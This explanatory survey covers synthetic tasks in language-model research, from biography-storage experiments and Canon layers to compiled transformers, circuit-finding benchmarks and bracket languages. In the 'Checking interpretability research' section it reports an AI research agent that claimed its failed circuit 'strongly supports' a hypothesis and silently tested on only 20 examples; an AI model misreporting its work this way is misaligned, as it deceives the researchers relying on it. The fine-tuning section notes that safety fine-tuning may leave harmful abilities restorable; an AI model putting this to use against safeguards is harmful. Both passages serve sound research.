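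With one biography per person and the sentences always in the order above, the model answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were about birth dates, which directly follow the name. A model of the same size, trained on the same facts but with five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly.

A bigger model, with 682 million parameters, had the same problem even after training on each person's single biography 1,350 times. It could learn the answers for the people in the fine-tuning set, but it failed on everyone else with every fine-tuning setting the researchers tried.

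Rewording the biographies and reordering their sentences both helped. Five wordings in a fixed order gave 41% accuracy, and the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%. But when each person had only one biography, with its sentences in random order, accuracy was 4.4%. The training data therefore needs several versions of each person's facts, not just variety across the whole dataset.

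### Where the facts become readable

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes at six places in each biography, just before each attribute. At every place, they trained the probes to predict all the attributes, including those still to come. The probes were linear except for a small adjustment to the model's token embeddings.

Suppose the training data contains only the biography above for Nora. When the model has read only her name and "was born on", a probe for her employer does about as well as guessing. It does hardly better after her birth date, home town, university and major. Its accuracy jumps to nearly 100% only at "worked for".

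Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model has linked "Delta Air Lines" to everything that comes before it in the biography. During training, the same four facts always came before Nora's employer, and together they identify her about as well as her name does, so the model never had to predict the employer from her name alone. A question about her employer contains her name but not those facts, so the model can't connect her to Delta.

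Now suppose Nora has five biographies with the sentences shuffled. There is a 60% chance that at least one mentions Delta before any other attribute, so that the model has to predict it from the name alone. Even if none does, the facts before Delta vary between biographies, so the name is the most reliable clue. In models trained this way, probes could read all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy right after the name. Fine-tuning then only has to teach the model to use the facts it already retrieves from the name in its answers.

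In another test, the researchers gave the models only a person's name and probed for that person's attributes. Across the training datasets, probe accuracy closely tracked how well the models answered questions after fine-tuning.

The same kind of probe fails on the model trained on single biographies, so the probe can't be supplying the facts itself. The researchers showed that varied biographies both improve the model's answers and let probes read the facts earlier. However, they did not patch or ablate the activations, so the claim that the model answers by using what the probes read rests on the correlation between the two.

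### Facts that work in only one direction

Training on reworded biographies does not teach a model to name a person from their attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. Even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the first name, accuracy was close to zero on people outside the fine-tuning set. This was also true for models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, for larger models with three different architectures, and for datasets with millions of people.

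All these biographies began with the name, so the models had learned to predict attributes from names but not names from attributes. Accuracy improved when the researchers moved the names to later in the biographies. They point out that the question is then no longer reversed, because the training text also gives the attributes before the name.

They found a similar imbalance in GPT-4 in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, since nobody outside OpenAI can check what GPT-4 was trained on. Current models may perform differently.

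The models also had trouble using a fact without writing it down first. A model could give someone's full birth date yet fail to give the year alone, which comes last in the American date format. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, a model that knew nearly everyone's birth month was right 76% of the time about whether the month was even-numbered. When it wrote down the month before answering, accuracy was 94%. To compare two people's majors on an arbitrary ranking, the model had to name both majors first. When it didn't name them, it was right 54% of the time after fine-tuning on 50,000 people, compared with 99.6% when it did.

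### Two bits per parameter

Because the facts are random, researchers can calculate how much information they contain. Nora's birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify. Her birth city, one of 200, takes 7.6 bits. Her university, major and employer take another 23, and the city where she works adds nothing because the employer determines it. The total is about 47 bits, not counting her name.

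Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, used this kind of calculation to measure storage capacity. They calculated the minimum number of bits a trained model must have stored from how accurately it predicted names and attributes, then divided that by its number of parameters. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, Nora's attributes take up the equivalent of about 23 parameters.

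Capacity also depends on what else is in the training data. When there were seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times during training, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, although the models received no explanation of the token. In real training data, a website's domain name could play the same role.

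Storing each parameter with 8 bits of precision after training didn't reduce capacity, but 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. Their estimate of the knowledge in those texts is much less certain than their estimate of the model's capacity. It assumes that about 20 billion words of prose contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, and nobody can count the facts in ordinary prose the way they can count the invented facts about Nora.

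### From explanation to advice about training data

Based on the biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li recommended that developers rewrite important but rare documents in many forms before pretraining, and include questions and answers in pretraining instead of saving them all for fine-tuning.

The advice about rewriting follows from the central test, but a developer may not need to rewrite everything. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra material has to resemble the biographies.

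The advice about questions comes from an experiment that trained a model from the start on everyone's biographies mixed with questions about half of the people. Even with one biography per person, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. It first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Presumably it had to store the facts under people's names to answer the questions, and then began to store facts from biographies in the same way. However, 80% of the training entries were questions, far more than any developer would include in general pretraining.

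Rewriting has since become common. Nvidia built the web dataset Nemotron-CC partly by having language models rewrite pages, which Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) describes as an application of the idea. In Nvidia's tests, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.0 and 53.2 for two other filtered web datasets. Nvidia also filtered its pages differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to rewriting.

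Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) test both recommendations more closely in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They took Llama 3.1 8B, which had already finished its training, and taught it the contents of 265 fictional stories, using questions and answers about the stories and new versions of them, all written by other models. This text is not strictly a synthetic task, but the experiment shows whether the advice works on real documents.

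The researchers compared each method with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Rewritten stories alone and questions alone both stopped helping before they matched RAG. An equal mix of the two kept improving accuracy up to 700 million tokens, about 400 times the length of the original stories. The model then answered 67.0% of a benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly, a relative gain of 2.6% over RAG. Focusing each rewritten story on a particular question increased the gain to 4.4%. Across two models and three sets of documents, this recipe beat RAG in five of six cases.

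To find out what the questions contribute, Han and colleagues replaced the questions about the stories with questions about medical records. The medical questions still worked better than rewritten stories alone, so some of the benefit comes from practice at recalling facts. Questions about the stories worked best, which suggests they also help the model store the content.

These results support combining rewriting with questions, but they complicate the advice on timing. Allen-Zhu and Li warn that fine-tuning is often too late, yet Han and colleagues added new facts after pretraining. The findings are compatible if what matters is the form in which a model first learns a fact. Nora's single biography is a problem because the model has already stored her facts in an awkward way before it trains on the questions, whereas Han and colleagues' model saw the rewritten stories and the questions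 together.

Han and colleagues also disagree with Allen-Zhu and Li about how large the rewriting model needs to be. Allen-Zhu and Li consider small models adequate, since rewriting requires no knowledge of the facts. Han and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote clearly more useful new versions than an 8-billion-parameter one, although it was hardly better at writing questions.

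### Canon layers

Researchers can also use synthetic tasks to improve a model's architecture, without having to train the final model on the synthetic data. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, developed a small component this way called a Canon layer, named after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody with a delay.

An ordinary transformer needs attention even to pass information from one token to the next, as in the first step of an induction circuit. A Canon layer gives each position direct access to the three before it:

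*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀ ⊙ *h*ₜ + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₃

Here *h*ₜ is the list of numbers at position *t*, each *w* is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The full version adds this step before and inside both the attention part and the MLP of every transformer layer.

Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers on five synthetic tasks: following a chain of links, listing everything an item depends on, remembering biographies, working out nested sums modulo 23, and producing sentences from an ambiguous grammar. In the biography task, each person appeared only 100 times in training, because differences between architectures largely disappear after 1,000 exposures. Canon layers increased the amount the models stored by 10% to 15%. They improved chain-following much more. In one version of that task, a standard transformer almost always failed at four links,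 while one with Canon layers was right more than half the time at eight.

Canon layers at first showed no clear benefit in ordinary pretraining. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, changing only the random starting point could shift benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, more than most differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu then repeated the comparison with at least ten times as much text, from Nemotron-CC. The table gives scores without and with Canon layers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The last column shows how much less text the Canon model needed to match the standard model's final MMLU score.

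| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Text saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

Canon layers add at most 0.15% to the parameter count. They slow each training step by about 13% in a simple implementation and by 2% to 3% in an optimised one, so most of the reduction in training text carries over to computation.

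The gains are small but consistent. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates, and in every row of the table the worse Canon run had a higher benchmark average than the better standard run. However, he didn't repeat runs with different random seeds, because a run at the largest size cost about $100,000. The Canon models also used a different form of position encoding, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the layers. It is also unclear whether the benefit became visible because of the longer training or the better text.

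### Whether templated text is too regular

The invented biographies are far simpler than text on the web. Each one covers the same six attributes, and every sentence comes from one of a few hundred templates. A model might fail on such text for reasons that never arise with other text.

The 9.7% result is more relevant to facts that appear only once, or always in the same form, such as those in a company's internal documents, than to facts about well-known people. Web pages describe well-known people in many ways and in different orders, which Allen-Zhu and Li give as the reason large models can answer questions about them. The result is therefore not an estimate of how often models trained on the web fail to use what they have read.

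The templates don't seem to cause the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li also had a Llama model write the biographies, which made their wording and order more natural. With one such biography per person, the fine-tuned model answered 10.0% of the questions correctly, and adding celebrities raised this to 76.3%. They report that another group later confirmed their results on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. However, the Llama-written biographies still put the same six attributes in a short paragraph, so they are a better test of the effect of wording than of content.

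The simplicity of the data may even hide part of the problem. Most of Nora's attributes are independent, whereas facts about real people often predict one another. The one dependent attribute, the city where a person works, was usually the hardest to retrieve, because the models tended to link it to the employer instead of the person. Models trained on real text may form such indirect links more often.

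*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the biographies because no fact in them follows from another, so a correct answer must come from recall rather than reasoning. It also cites earlier work as evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large language models do.

In larger experiments, Canon layers improved transformers trained on web text, as results on the synthetic tasks had predicted, but those results did not correctly predict how well the transformers would reason. Allen-Zhu gave the larger models three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of the second three was born. This takes two steps, compared with up to 16 in the longest version of the chain task. Even the transformers with 8 billion parameters answered correctly only about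 half the time, and guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The small models had practised following chains throughout their training, while web text contains few such exercises. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding chain exercises early in pretraining, but has not tested this at the larger scale.

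## Testing interpretability methods on transformers whose algorithm is known

Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained model uses, so researchers have no correct answer to check an explanation against. For example, the two groups who disagreed about networks trained on rearrangements had no known algorithm to compare their explanations with.

This also makes it hard to test methods that search for circuits automatically. Developers have often scored such methods against the heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand in GPT-2 small. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) patched that model's components one at a time and found that some components outside the published circuit affected the output more than some inside it. A search method that included those outside components would get a lower score, even though it may be right to include them.

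Researchers can avoid the problem by first choosing an algorithm, then building a transformer that carries it out and checking whether an interpretability method recovers the algorithm.

### From a program to a set of weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each variable is a sequence with one value per position. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together act like an attention head and move information between positions. For each position, `select` marks the positions that meet some condition, and `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

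Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for sorting, counting tokens and checking brackets. Other researchers have since used variants such as C-RASP to predict which tasks transformers can learn to do on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

A RASP program describes what a transformer could compute. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns the program into the weights of a transformer that computes it, with no training. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

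```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier positions. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the marked positions.

Tracr works out which operations depend on which, turns each into an MLP or attention block, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each operation comes after the ones it depends on. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. This model uses 14 dimensions per position. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

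The compiled model has two layers. The attention part of the first layer does nothing, because the program starts with an elementwise operation, and the first MLP then writes `is_x`. An attention head in the second layer writes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP does nothing. For the input x a c x, the two variables are:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the first layer's MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
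| `frac_prevs`, from the second layer's attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the third token, the head should spread its attention equally over the first three positions and ignore the fourth. Softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the softmax, which leaves almost no weight on positions the head should ignore. The head then averages the values 1, 0 and 0 and gets 1/3.

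### Why compiled weights are unrealistic

A method that works on a compiled model may fail on a trained one. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream, so a researcher can read the computation directly from it. Trained networks, however, seem to store many features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

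Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The running-fraction model worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate when compressed, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. The original model marked each number's target position with a one in a list of zeros, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Even this limited training had changed the computation, so the program no longer described the model exactly.

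For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method. Another limitation of RASP is that its programs produce definite outputs, whereas many circuits in language models only make some tokens more likely and others less likely.

### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a benchmark that combines a known algorithm with trained weights. They use a compiled model as a template and assign each of its working parts to a component of a new, untrained network. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, more than the algorithm needs, so some heads have no assigned role.

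Training uses pairs of inputs, *b* and *s*. Write *C*(*b*, *V* ← *s*) for the compiled model's output on *b* when variable *V* takes the value it would have on *s*, and use the same notation for the new network *N*. If *y* is the correct output for *b*, training reduces three losses:

loss(*C*(*b*, *V* ← *s*), *N*(*b*, *V*′ ← *s*))

loss(*y*, *N*(*b*, *U* ← *s*))

loss(*y*, *N*(*b*))

Here *V*′ is the component assigned to *V*, and *U* is a component with no role. The first loss trains each assigned component to perform its role, the second keeps the other components from affecting the answer, and the third trains the undisturbed network to answer correctly.

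Suppose *b* is x a c x and *s* is a x x a. If `is_x` takes its values from *s* (0, 1, 1 and 0), the compiled model outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The new network must give the same output when the MLP assigned to `is_x` receives its activations from *s*. It must still output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 when a head with no role receives its activations from *s*.

An earlier training method by Geiger and colleagues lacked the second loss. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without it answered correctly, but components with no assigned role often affected the output.

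InterpBench contains 86 networks. Most implement compiled programs, and one implements a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. On the running-fraction task, the InterpBench network's weight distribution was far closer to an ordinarily trained network's than the compiled model's was.

The circuits in these networks are known only in a limited sense. In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, patching a single component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. But when they replaced the activations of all outside components with their averages at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the network. Setting single outside components to zero also changed some outputs. They suspect that such interventions push activations outside their normal range, but concede that the zeroing results may mean the circuits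 are not entirely correct. For 69 networks added later, they patched about half of the outside components together during training to keep these components from compensating for one another.

### How circuit-finding methods scored

When the circuit is known, researchers can score a method by how well it separates connections inside the circuit from those outside. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

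Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose removal makes little difference. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible, and a variant masks connections instead. Edge attribution patching uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, to estimate at once the effect of patching each connection. A refined version averages gradients over several steps.

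ACDC did best on InterpBench, although the refined version of edge attribution patching was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain edge attribution patching did worst. ACDC outperformed subnetwork probing by a large margin, whereas an earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had not clearly separated the two. The benchmark may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks were trained until they passed every intervention test.

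Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, extended the comparison to pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks were the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits for these, so they measured faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the circuit runs normally:

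*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

In this formula, *m* measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that fits a contrasting input. *N* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit patched from the contrasting input, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. A value of 1 means the circuit accounts for the whole gap in scores.

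A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so a method could score better by including more of the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore had each method produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One measure is the average distance between *f* and 1 across these sizes, and a score of 0 is best. The other is the average of *f*, which favours circuits that help the model answer correctly.

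They also trained one network with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, following the InterpBench approach. The table compares AUROC on that network with the distance measure on two pretrained models for the same task.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
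| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Refined version, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Refined version, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching each connection separately measures its effect exactly, but it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, which compares what components write and read without intervening on them, matched one of the refined gradient methods on the known circuit but hardly beat random scores on Qwen.

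A method's faithfulness on pretrained models therefore may not reliably indicate whether it finds the true circuit. But one network is weak evidence, and small differences in AUROC mean little when random scores get 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

MIB also tests methods for finding a particular quantity in the activations, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a method has found the carry, patching it from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. A method that learns directions from examples of the target quantity did best overall, but even in its best layer, patching the carry gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time in Llama and 35% in Gemma. The test can't show whether the method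 missed the carry or these models don't use one. With a compiled model, the researcher would already know whether it uses a carry.

### Later benchmarks and the reverse approach

Faithfulness scores also depend on what researchers substitute for the activations outside the circuit. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, the choice between zeros, averages and activations from other inputs can reverse the ranking of methods, so the toolkit reports several checks together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. It also notes the concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to ordinarily trained transformers.

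There are still few known circuits to test methods on. GPT-4 wrote most of the programs behind InterpBench, including 59 from a collection of 121 described in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) added new pairs of models and tasks to InterpBench because training a system to locate circuits in models it has not seen before required more examples.

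RASP can also be used to extract a program from a trained model. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a small transformer as a long RASP program, then uses interventions to find a short part that is enough for the task. This method often recovered simple programs from transformers that generalized to longer inputs than those in training. This suggests that ordinary training can produce algorithms like those researchers write by hand and compile into transformers, at least in small models trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages.

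### Whether fine-tuning removes an ability or covers it

Researchers can also use models with a known ability to study how later training affects that ability. A fine-tuned model that stops doing something may have lost the ability, or may still have it but no longer show it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using compiled models and small transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

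In the main example, a model that can count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string is fine-tuned to count "b". The researchers built the first ability directly into the weights of the compiled models. For the trained models, they varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that involved counting "b", from 0.1% to 30%.

They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by making strings with exactly one more "b" than "a". On those strings, a model can keep counting "a" and add one. The researchers call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

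When the model had been trained very little on counting "b" before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model did well only on test strings where the shortcut worked. With more of this earlier training, it learned to count "b" properly as long as the shortcut sometimes failed in the fine-tuning data. So fine-tuning could build on an ability the model already had, but when that ability was weak, the fine-tuned model tended to rely on a shortcut.

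Several tests showed that the ability to count "a" had survived:

- **Pruning.** After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (small adjustments to the weights), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's accuracy at counting "a" and made it worse at the new task. The researchers chose the neurons that most improved the old task when deleted, but so few deletions could hardly have created a counting ability from nothing.
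- **Probing.** Linear probes could still read the number of "a"s from the activations in most conditions. They did worse when the researchers used a higher learning rate on a model with little practice at counting "b".
- **Attention.** In the compiled model, the attention head continued to attend to "a" after fine-tuning with a low learning rate.

The researchers then trained the models to count "a" again. Models with enough earlier practice at counting "b" recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A model that had originally learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The models with little practice, whose old ability fine-tuning had damaged most, therefore relearned it only modestly faster than that model learned it.

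Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. At the higher learning rate, 12% to 44% of the stories had a twist before retraining, and 56% to 88% had one after 30 steps. For a model that had never seen stories with twists, the share rose from 12% to 31% in the same number of steps and reached 81% after 3,000, so earlier exposure mainly made learning faster.

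This matters for safety because developers fine-tune language models to stop them from giving harmful answers. If the underlying ability survives, someone with access to the weights could restore it with little further training. Jain and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on an unrelated task could remove the protection by accident. Their experiments support the first concern more directly, since they retrained the models on the ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. The models were far smaller than current language models, and higher learning rates sometimes changed them more deeply.

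### Checking interpretability research by running it

Even a sound method gives wrong results if researchers apply it badly or overstate what they found. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) presents an AI system that checks interpretability research by reading the report and running the code. The system also has a fresh AI agent repeat the experiments without seeing the original report, and tests whether the findings extend to other models or data.

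They applied it to 30 projects. Ten were published projects with code written by people, ten were open questions investigated by an AI agent, and ten were attempts by an AI agent to replicate known results. The replication tasks included modular addition, classifying balanced brackets, finding the largest number in a list, detecting induction heads, and several circuits in GPT-2.

In the most striking failure, a replication of the Mary-and-John circuit, the agent reported that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, meaning that it slightly favored the wrong one. In an acronym-prediction task, the agent evaluated its circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this in its report.

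Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of consistency between the plan, results and conclusions. These failure rates may be misleadingly high, because a missing software package or the absence of error bars was enough to fail a check, and the system marked a check as passed only if it passed in all three runs.

The system agreed with human judges on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the judges had identified, plus 51 they had missed. When it could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. The human judges were three of the researchers themselves, with only one judge per project.

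In the replication tasks, unlike in open questions, the evaluator can compare a result with a documented circuit. But the research agent may have read about that circuit during training. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is why the agent reported success on the Mary-and-John task despite its own results. Compiling a newly written program into weights would avoid this problem, because the agent could not have read the answer.

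## Balanced brackets as an object of study and as training data

Some researchers train small transformers on strings of balanced brackets to find out how the models keep track of nesting. Others train a model briefly on brackets before training it on text, hoping that it will then learn language faster.

### Three bracket languages

The simplest bracket language, 1-Dyck, has one type of bracket, and every opening bracket needs a closing partner later in the string. To check a string, count the depth at each position *i*:

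depth(*i*) = opening brackets up to *i* − closing brackets up to *i*

The string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string `(())` has depths 1, 2, 1, 0 and passes. The string `())(` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0 and fails, although it contains two brackets of each kind.

*k*-Dyck has *k* types of bracket and requires proper nesting, so it includes `([])` but not `([)]`. *k*-Shuffle Dyck includes both, because brackets of different types may cross as long as each type balances on its own.

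| String | Round depth | Square depth | Total depth | 2-Dyck | 2-Shuffle Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `([])` | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| `([)]` | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | no | yes |
| `(]` | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | 1, 0 | no | no |

One depth count per type is enough to check *k*-Shuffle Dyck. To check *k*-Dyck, a program also has to track which unclosed bracket opened last. It usually does this with a stack, a list that gains an entry with each opening bracket and loses its last entry with each closing one.

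### Many solutions to one task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a researcher can tell how a transformer solves *k*-Dyck by looking at only one part of it. The researchers trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. The models had to predict the correct closing bracket.

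Earlier researchers found heads that attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. After `([]`, for example, such a head attends to the round bracket, which is the one to close next. This behavior resembles a stack, but it doesn't establish that transformers solve the task with one.

Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the balanced-bracket task in many other ways. They considered two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Such a model can handle strings of any length only if matching brackets cancel out in the second layer. Suppose a thousand complete pairs come between an opening bracket and the point where the model must close it. If each pair added even a small amount to the second layer's sum, together they would outweigh the opening bracket's contribution.

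Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that spreads attention equally over the whole string. After `([][]`, the contributions of the two square pairs can cancel and leave only that of the round bracket. Models with attention fixed to be uniform learned the task with over 99% accuracy.

Ordinary training also led to varied solutions. The researchers trained each architecture from 40 random starting points and measured the squared distance between the models' attention patterns on the same string. The average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, though their attention patterns typically did not look like a stack. When the researchers fixed the first layer to pass on type and depth in one format, the average distance fell to 0.24. Other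 formats and learning rates still led to different patterns.

Deleting selected weights from a large random transformer can leave a network that closely approximates a smaller transformer. Wen and colleagues also proved that two such deletions can produce networks that compute different functions but share one weight matrix. A researcher who examined only that matrix could not tell the networks apart.

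These results are evidence against explanations based on a single part of a model. Wen and colleagues do not extend this criticism to analyses of a whole circuit, such as the one for modular addition.

The theory also helped improve the models, which did much worse on long strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Adding a penalty for predictions that changed when complete pairs came before the string made matching brackets cancel out more closely and improved accuracy on long strings.

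It may be easier to establish what a bracket model tracks than how it tracks it. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer models on *k*-Shuffle Dyck to predict every bracket that could legally come next. Linear probes could read the depth of each bracket type from the final activations. When Singh deleted one direction that a probe relied on in a model trained on six bracket types, the share of strings the model predicted without any error fell from 100% to almost zero. Deleting random directions had no effect.

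This is not very surprising, because a closing bracket is legal exactly when its type has a depth above zero, so a model needs that information in some form to predict perfectly. Singh also changed only the activations that go into the output layer, so the experiment does not show how the model computes the depth.

Language models that learned brackets from ordinary text and code handle them in a less orderly way. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on completing lines of code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing brackets. Every model succeeded when one or two brackets were missing, but all the GPT-2 models failed every time when four were missing. The researchers found many heads and neurons that each promoted some number of closing brackets, but most were reliable for only one number. In CodeLlama-7b,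 only one head out of 1,024 was reliable for all four numbers, and on its own it was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the full model. Strengthening the reliable components raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% in some models.

### Predicting what a model will do with new strings

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained models on data that fit two rules and tried to predict which rule each model had learned.

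Li and colleagues trained models to judge whether strings of up to 40 round brackets were valid. In the training data, valid strings were balanced and invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify every string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as `())(`, which have equal totals but the wrong order. These strings were kept for testing.

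They trained 270 models with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the weight decay, the random starting point and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the new strings, 66 models followed the counting rule and accepted all of them, while 28 rejected at least 90%. The other models fell in between.

The models in between included 18 with one layer and no weight decay that accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

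The researchers then tried to predict each model's rule using only its attention on familiar strings. They looked for heads that distinguish positions with negative depth from other positions by giving one group more attention than the other. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. A model that only compares totals would not need such a head.

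Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head. This fits the proof by Wen and colleagues that a transformer can check nesting without an attention pattern that reveals it is doing so.

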